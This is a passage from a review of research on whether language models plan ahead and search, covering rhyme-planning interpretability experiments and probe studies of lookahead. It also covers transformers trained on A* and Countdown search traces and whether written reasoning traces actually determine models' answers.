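| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | Features for particular words | Improvises |
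| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, 0.6–14 billion parameters | Features for rhyme sounds | Plans forwards but seldom backwards |
| Jacopin | Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B | Features for rhyme groups or words | Commits just before the last word |

Changing a rhyme this way is weak evidence of planning, because even a model that improvises needs a record of how the first line ended. Steering towards "-ight" may only change this record, which the model then uses at the end of the second line. The circuit that Hanna and Ameisen found in Qwen works much like this. The "green" injections in Haiku are harder to explain this way. If they had only changed Haiku's record of how the first line ended, we'd expect it to write a rhyme for "green", such as "seen", rather than "green" itself.

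Maar and colleagues therefore also test whether the second line leads up to its rhyme. They delete the first line and the last word of the second, and let the model fill in the missing word. All the models chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance. But a shared topic could also produce the rhyme. The line that ended in "sing" followed one about a bird's wing, and a line about a bird may lead to "sing" without any plan. The comparison with chance is also less demanding than Hanna and Ameisen's comparison between two second lines, so a model that plans backward only a little could pass this test and fail theirs.

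Nainani and colleagues' test is strict in a different way, because it requires a feature for a particular word. A model that had chosen a sound but not yet a word would count as improvising. This could well happen, since the Qwen models represent a rhyme through separate features for its vowel and final consonant.

In a correction from July 2026, Jacopin reports that interventions at the line break, the effective position in Haiku, have no effect in the two small models tested. The experiment had initially looked like a replication of the Haiku result. Its prompts were four-line poems that lacked only their final word. In one poem, injecting a feature for "around" at the last position raised the word's probability from about 5 in 100 million to 46%, while injecting it anywhere else had no effect.

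When the rhyme is the very next word, there are no words in between for it to influence. The experiment therefore tests how early in a single forward pass the model settles on its next word, and whether later layers can reverse the choice. In one test, injecting a contradictory feature in later layers did not reverse it. For Gemma, this fits improvisation better than planning across a line.

Model size probably explains some of the remaining disagreement. Planning increased with size within the Qwen family, but even its 14-billion-parameter model is small by current standards, so these results are a poor guide to the largest models. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models learn to plan only after they have used up easier ways to reduce their errors. Teacher forcing may also discourage planning, because a model that wrongly predicts "a" still receives the correct "an" before predicting the next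 word. Reinforcement learning on a model's own text may encourage planning more, because the model has to continue from its mistakes.

### How far ahead can we read?

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, measure how much a model's early activations reveal about its later ones. They use *mutual information*, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

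I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

The sum runs over all pairs of values. If A and B are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, the mutual information is one bit when they always match and zero when they're independent. Activations contain too many numbers for a direct calculation, so the researchers trained another network to compress them into a limited set of codes. They then compared the code for everything the model had computed before answering with the code for its final activations at each later token.

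They applied this to small transformers trained from scratch. On an invented grammar, the mutual information fell to about a fifth of its starting value over ten tokens. But in path-finding, when two nodes lay between the start and the goal, the early activations contained more information about the second node than the first. This is what we'd expect if the network worked back from the goal.

Each path-finding puzzle had two correct routes and one wrong one, with no shared nodes in between. The researchers asked whether the early activations also contained information about the correct route that the network didn't choose. With ordinary next-token training, these activations shared 7.6 times as much information with that route as with the wrong one on short puzzles, and 1.45 times as much on longer ones.

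This doesn't show that the network compares routes, because a network that traced back from the goal would probably also pick up both correct routes without comparing them. A network searching forwards would have to represent the wrong route too, at least until it rejected it. The measurements are also only correlations, since the researchers didn't change the unused route to see whether the answer depended on it.

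Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, examined the reasoning that models write before an answer. They trained probes to predict, from each point in the reasoning, the next tokens (up to eight), the final answer and the reasoning's total length. They studied Qwen3-32B and a smaller model that they had trained specifically on the study's 12 tasks.

In one task, the model has to decide whether a digit appears an even or odd number of times in a sequence, and it counts through the sequence in writing. Immediately after the second-to-last digit, the probes gave the right answer a probability of 51% in both models, no better than guessing. After the last digit, this rose to 97% in the specially trained model and 94% in Qwen3-32B. Checking the last digit ahead of time would have settled the answer, but the probes showed no sign that the models had done this.

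The probes couldn't predict far ahead in the text either. For the specially trained model, a probe's top five guesses included the right token more than half the time for the next two tokens, but accuracy generally fell after that. The probes did better on tasks where the reasoning follows a regular format. They could also predict the length of the reasoning in the digit-counting task, but longer sequences take longer to count anyway.

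On general-knowledge questions, the probes could partly read the answer from the start. But these early readings were less accurate than the answers the model gave when it skipped the reasoning. The researchers interpret the early readings as reflecting a rough impression of the answer, not the result of a plan.

A model may be able to look further ahead than it appears to when it writes out its reasoning. It gains little by computing the next step beforehand if it is about to write that step down. GPT-5.4 managed up to seven steps in star graphs when it couldn't write anything down. The probes may also have missed information stored in a form they couldn't read.

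### Candidates without consequences

Haiku comes closest to meeting the requirements for runtime search. It represents a later word, and the words it writes before that one depend on the representation. To get from "rabbit" to "like a", Haiku may also have worked out what could lead up to "rabbit", although it could have recalled a familiar kind of phrase instead.

The evidence that Haiku compares alternatives is weaker. "Rabbit" and "habit" were active at the same time, and suppressing one led Haiku to use the other, so it had at least two candidates. But it could have ranked them by how well they rhymed and suited a line about a carrot, without working out what sort of line each one required. None of the rhyming experiments shows a model choosing between two words by comparing the lines that would lead to them.

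Researchers could test this by making one candidate harder to reach while leaving the word just as suitable, such as by telling the model not to use comparisons in the second line. "Rabbit" would still rhyme and still go with carrots, but "like a starving rabbit" would not be allowed. If the "rabbit" features then became weaker at the line break and "habit" took over, the model might be considering how it would get to the word. They would also need a first line where the best candidate doesn't depend on a comparison, to check that the instruction doesn't simply discourage animal words.

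## What do transformers learn from written-out searches?

A language model that writes out its reasoning can put candidates and their consequences into the text for its later forward passes to read. *State over Tokens* (2025) describes the written tokens as carrying a computation's state from one pass to the next. The star-graph models, for example, handled 20 steps once they had learned to write out the path.

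Ordinary search programs can record every step as they run, which can produce plenty of training text. Several research teams have trained transformers on these search traces. It's easy to check a trace, but harder to establish that a network's answer comes from the search it has written.

### Turning A* into text

In a maze, A* keeps a list of squares it has reached but not yet explored from. It next explores from the square with the lowest sum of steps from the start and estimated steps to the goal. In *Beyond A** (2024), Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues write "create" when a square joins the list and "close" when A* explores from it. After either word, the line gives the square's coordinates, the number of steps from the start and the estimate, which is the distance to the goal ignoring walls.

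The example below is theirs, without the maze's third column, which the search never reaches:

```
(0,2) start    (1,2) wall
(0,1)          (1,1)
(0,0)          (1,0) goal
```

```
create 0 2 c0 c3     the start, at least three steps from the goal
close  0 2 c0 c3
create 0 1 c1 c2     its only free neighbour
close  0 1 c1 c2
create 0 0 c2 c1     two ways to go on, each with a sum of 3
create 1 1 c2 c1
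close  0 0 c2 c1     A* picks one of them
create 1 0 c3 c0     the goal
close  1 0 c3 c0
plan   0 2, 0 1, 0 0, 1 0
```

Given a maze, the network learns to write the trace and then the plan, one token at a time. To get the seventh line right, it has to find the squares still on the list and compare their sums. To get the eighth right, it has to identify the squares next to (0,0) and determine which are walls. Writing a correct trace for a new maze therefore requires both a transition model and a comparison of alternatives, spread over many forward passes.

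### Searchformer

Lehnert and colleagues trained some networks to write the trace and the plan, and others to write only the plan. With 100,000 training mazes or fewer, the plan-only networks did much worse. The networks that wrote traces exactly reproduced A*'s output, often thousands of tokens long, on more than 90% of new mazes.

The advantage was smaller in Sokoban, where the researchers used 200 new puzzles:

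| Training text | Parameters | Solved | Solved optimally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 45 million | 90.3% | 86.8% |
| Trace and plan | 45 million | 92.5% | 90.8% |
| Shortened traces (Searchformer) | 45 million | 95.5% | 93.7% |
| Plan only | 175 million | 95.7% | 90.0% |
| Trace and plan | 175 million | 95.2% | 93.2% |
| Plan only | 757 million | 96.5% | 92.2% |

With 175 million parameters, the plan-only network solved slightly more puzzles than the network that wrote traces, but it found fewer optimal plans. So for Sokoban puzzles of this size, a network can do nearly as well without writing out a search.

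To get the shortened traces, the researchers had the smallest trace-writing network produce 32 traces for each training puzzle. They kept the shortest one if it ended in an optimal plan and was shorter than the original, and trained the network further on the result. After three rounds, the network, now called Searchformer, wrote traces that were on average 26.8% shorter than those of A* on the puzzles it solved optimally.

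Searchformer may have learned to make better choices than A*. The version of A* that produced its training traces broke ties at random, so some searches were short by luck. A network trained on the shortest ones could learn to predict the lucky choices, which would give it a better heuristic. But a network can also shorten a trace by leaving out steps. In that case, some of the search may have moved into the forward passes, or stored rules may have replaced it.

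### Dropping parts of the trace

In *Dualformer*, Su, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) deliberately left steps out of the training traces. Each time a training example was used, the network received either the full trace or one of four reduced versions. The mildest reduction removed the "close" lines. The next also removed the costs, which would reduce the example above to the five squares that A* created. The third also removed 30% of the "create" lines at random, and the last removed the whole trace. After training, the researchers could make the network write a trace first or give the plan immediately, or they could let it do either.

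The table gives the results for 30 × 30 mazes. A maze counts as a success if at least one of 64 attempts finds a shortest route.

| Network | Success | Average trace length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on plans only | 30.0% | none |
| Dualformer, plan only | 80.0% | none |
| Trained on full traces | 93.3% | 1,538 |
| Dualformer, trace first | 97.6% | 854 |
| Dualformer, free to choose | 96.6% | 617 |

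This measure is lenient, since a network that found a shortest route on only 5% of independent attempts would succeed on 96% of mazes. The first two rows are still worth comparing because neither network writes a trace and both have the same number of parameters. Dualformer evidently learned something from training on traces that it can use without writing one. This could be a search within its layers or better heuristics for choosing a route, and we can't tell which from the success rates.

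Another test suggests that Dualformer hadn't learned A* as a general method. Su and colleagues trained a version on 20 × 20 mazes in which walls filled 30% to 50% of the squares. It solved all or nearly all new mazes of this kind, but none of the 50 mazes with 20% walls or the 50 with 10%, even when it wrote a trace. A* would solve these mazes easily. The researchers suspect that the network couldn't handle the shorter description of a maze with fewer walls, so it may have failed at reading the maze rather than at searching it.

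### Searches that include mistakes

In the number game Countdown, a player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. For example, 74, 24, 36 and 44 make 18, because 74 − 44 = 30, 36 − 24 = 12 and 30 − 12 = 18. *Stream of Search (SoS)* (Gandhi, Lee and colleagues, 2024) gives a search trace for this problem. The search first tries five ways of combining two of the numbers, then five ways of continuing from each. It generates all 30 of these partial solutions before going back to the pair 30 and 12 and finding the answer.

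A 250-million-parameter network trained on 500,000 written-out searches, produced by 12 simple search strategies. Only 57% of these searches reached the target. A second network trained on a correct solution to every problem, with no wrong turns. On new problems, the first network solved 51.3% and the second 25.7%, although the second had seen far more correct solutions.

The two networks' results differ partly because the first could try many combinations and check each one, while the second wrote down only one solution. If the second could make three independent attempts and keep any that worked, it would solve 1 − 0.743³ = 59% of the problems. In practice it would solve fewer, because it would tend to fail on the same problems each time. But generating several candidates and keeping one that works is search, so this explanation supports the view that the first network searches.

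The Countdown network's answers also depend more clearly on the written search than the maze networks' answers do. In Countdown, the solution is one of the lines in the trace, whereas a maze network writes its plan after the trace and could work it out from the maze alone. The Countdown network could in principle compute the answer before writing the trace, in which case the failed attempts would play no part in finding it. This seems unlikely for most problems, because the network trained on solutions alone rarely found the answer directly.

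The researchers then trained the searching network further, either on its own successful searches or by reinforcement learning with a reward for correct and short ones. This raised its accuracy by five or six percentage points. The improved networks also solved about 36% of a set of training problems whose original trace had failed. Another of the 12 strategies might have solved many of these, so a more informative test is a set of 10,000 problems that none of the strategies could solve. The networks solved about 4% of them. Gandhi and colleagues see this as a sign that the networks may discover new strategies. A less interesting possibility is that the original strategies discard the right option when it looks unpromising, and a network that copies them imperfectly sometimes keeps it.

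A follow-up, *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024), builds new training traces by joining failed searches to steps of the optimal solution.

### Correct answers after invalid traces

If a network gets its answer by writing out a search, mistakes in the written search should usually make the answer wrong. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, tested this on 30 × 30 mazes. They trained 380-million-parameter transformers from scratch on A* traces, with 500,000 examples each. One network trained on mazes without loops and another on mazes with randomly placed walls.

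A checking program replayed each trace the networks wrote and rejected the whole trace at the first error. In the small example, closing (1,1) before creating it would be an error, and so would creating the wall at (1,2). The program also rejected a trace if the plan didn't match it. For example, it would reject the trace above if the network then gave the route through (1,1), even though that route is as short as the one through (0,0).

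The first network found a correct route through 79.9% of new mazes without loops, and 97.7% of those routes came after a valid trace. The second network solved 56.2% of new mazes with random walls, and 81.1% of those solutions came after a valid trace. Correct answers came with valid traces less often on problems harder than those in training. In a separate experiment, a network solved only 16.2% of the hardest mazes, and barely half of those solutions came after a valid trace. Valmeekam and colleagues also found correct answers after invalid traces in the networks that Lehnert and colleagues had trained.

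The paper's claim of a "pronounced lack of correlation" between correct answers and valid traces is stronger than its figures support. For the network trained on random walls, they imply that a correct route followed about 97% of valid traces and only 10% of invalid ones, across all five types of test maze. The 97% is high partly because the checker rejects traces that don't match the plan, but if we count those traces as valid, the share is still at least 83%. A valid trace is therefore good evidence that the answer will be right, though it doesn't show that the network used the trace to find the answer.

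### Traces from the wrong maze

The paper's more surprising experiment kept every maze and its correct route but shuffled the traces, so that each maze came with a search of some other maze. The networks learned to write well-formed traces that had nothing to do with the problem. None of these traces was valid, yet the networks' routes were often correct:

| Training mazes | Training traces | Mazes without loops | Caves | Random walls |
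|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | none | 10.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Without loops | correct | 79.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Without loops | swapped | 83.3% | 11.7% | 0.2% |
| Random walls | correct | 40.8% | 62.1% | 56.2% |
| Random walls | swapped | 45.8% | 95.4% | 89.1% |

The networks trained on swapped traces can't have found their routes by following the searches they wrote out. So an improvement after training on traces doesn't show that a network has learned to search in text, which also weakens the case that Searchformer learned to do so.

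The extra text might help in at least two other ways. Each token gives the network another forward pass, which it could use to work on the real maze while writing about a different one. Or the benefit might come entirely from training, if predicting any A* trace teaches a network how squares connect. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest thinking of the text as an addition to the prompt that makes a correct answer more likely, whether or not it means anything to a reader.

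Networks trained on correct traces may have done worse than those trained on swapped ones because correct traces are hard to write. Among the networks trained on random walls, the one with correct traces made a formatting error in 31% of its responses, compared with 4% for the one with swapped traces. Such an error does more harm when a network has learned to rely on its trace.

The results were different for a language model that had already been trained on ordinary text. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 50,000 mazes without loops, with the A* traces written in English:

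| Training traces | Same type as in training | Mazes with long corridors | Caves |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.7% | 78.2% | 61.5% |
| Correct | 100.0% | 99.3% | 53.4% |
| Swapped | 98.0% | 76.6% | 38.1% |

The paper describes these results as largely consistent with the earlier ones, because training on swapped traces greatly improved the original model, which solved only 1.3% of the mazes in the first column. But training without traces improved it even more. In the mazes with long corridors, only correct traces helped, so the content of the trace seems to matter for this model. The caves are an exception, since the model did best there without traces.

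Reinforcement learning can also weaken the link between trace and answer. Valmeekam and colleagues trained their networks further, rewarding them only for correct routes. The network trained on mazes with random walls and correct traces improved its accuracy on such mazes from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct answers that followed a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. In the network trained on mazes without loops, the traces stayed valid even though the reward didn't depend on them.

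The length of a trace is an unreliable guide to how much searching a problem needs. When the network trained on mazes without loops was tested on mazes of that type, the lengths of its traces closely tracked the lengths of A*'s, with a rank correlation of 0.98. On mazes with random walls, the correlation was 0.02. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) also criticizes work that treats the length of a model's reasoning as a measure of its effort.

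### Do reasoning models explore systematically?

Reasoning models also learn from rewards for correct answers, and they write in ordinary language, which is harder to check than an A* trace. Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli (2025), in *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers*, got around this by giving models well-defined puzzles and asking them to record each step in a fixed format. They call an exploration systematic if it meets three conditions:

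- Every step follows the rules of the problem.
- It reaches a solution.
- It contains no step that could be removed without breaking the rules or losing a solution or a dead end.

The models broke these conditions in many ways. In one puzzle, the goal was to make 24 from 12, 13, 2 and 8, which has the solution 8 × (2 + 13 − 12). Claude Sonnet 3.7 kept returning to 12 + 13 − 8 + 2 = 19, as if trying it for the first time. QwQ-32B alternated between two ideas about 90 times until it ran out of tokens. In other puzzles, models skipped branches, went back to the wrong point after a dead end, or gave a final summary that left out most of what they had tried.

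Lu and colleagues use a simple calculation to show why such habits might not show up in easy tests. Suppose a model explores a tree with two branches at each fork, and keeps any given branch with probability q. If there are m solutions at depth d, its chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − q^(d−1))^m

With q = 0.9 and ten solutions, the model almost always succeeds at depth 5, but it succeeds 77% of the time at depth 20 and 6% of the time at depth 50.

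In a test of this decline, six models had to list all the different orderings of a set of items, some of which were identical. Every model found a smaller share of the orderings as the total grew, and the share fell faster for smaller models. But all six models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, and newer models can write correct plans of over a thousand steps for large Blocksworld problems. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well current models keep track of what they have tried.

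Unsystematic searches also count as searches. The first condition requires each state to be directly reachable from the one before. Read literally, that would exclude A* itself, which can jump from one branch to another.

### Changing the text to see what the answer depends on

A written search lets us read which candidates the model considered, check whether it worked out their consequences correctly, and see which ones it rejected. These are very hard to see in a single forward pass. But a model can learn to write text that looks like search without using that text to reach its answer, as the networks with swapped traces did.

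Conversely, a model can carry out a real computation in text that a reader can't follow. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) reports that removing everything except numbers and symbols from a model's written working had little effect on its performance. The researchers then replaced written numbers with special tokens that have no readable meaning. This worked better than the original text for multiplying two five-digit numbers, but did worse on problems with larger intermediate numbers.

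Researchers can test whether an answer depends on the text by editing the text and letting the model continue. In the small maze, changing the seventh line of the trace from closing (0,0) to closing (1,1) keeps the trace valid but makes its route go through (1,1). A network that reads its plan from the trace should switch to that route, while the edit should not affect a network that works out the plan from the maze alone, because both routes are equally short.

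The same kind of edit would work in Countdown. Suppose a model has written 74 − 44 = 30 and 36 − 24 = 12, and we change the 30 to 31. A model that uses its written results should next try 31 − 12 = 19, miss the target of 18, and keep searching. If it writes 30 − 12 = 18 anyway, it has either recomputed the 30 or determined the answer earlier.

Cutting the text short can help explain the results with swapped traces. If a network still finds the right route after only a few lines of an irrelevant trace, the benefit probably came from training. If its accuracy falls as the trace gets shorter, it may be using the extra forward passes to work on the maze. The drop could also come from the unfamiliar format, so a fair test would first train the network on irrelevant traces of many lengths.

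Outsiders can't always run these tests on commercial models. As *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* points out, some of these models show users only a summary of their reasoning, and editing the summary wouldn't change the text the model used.
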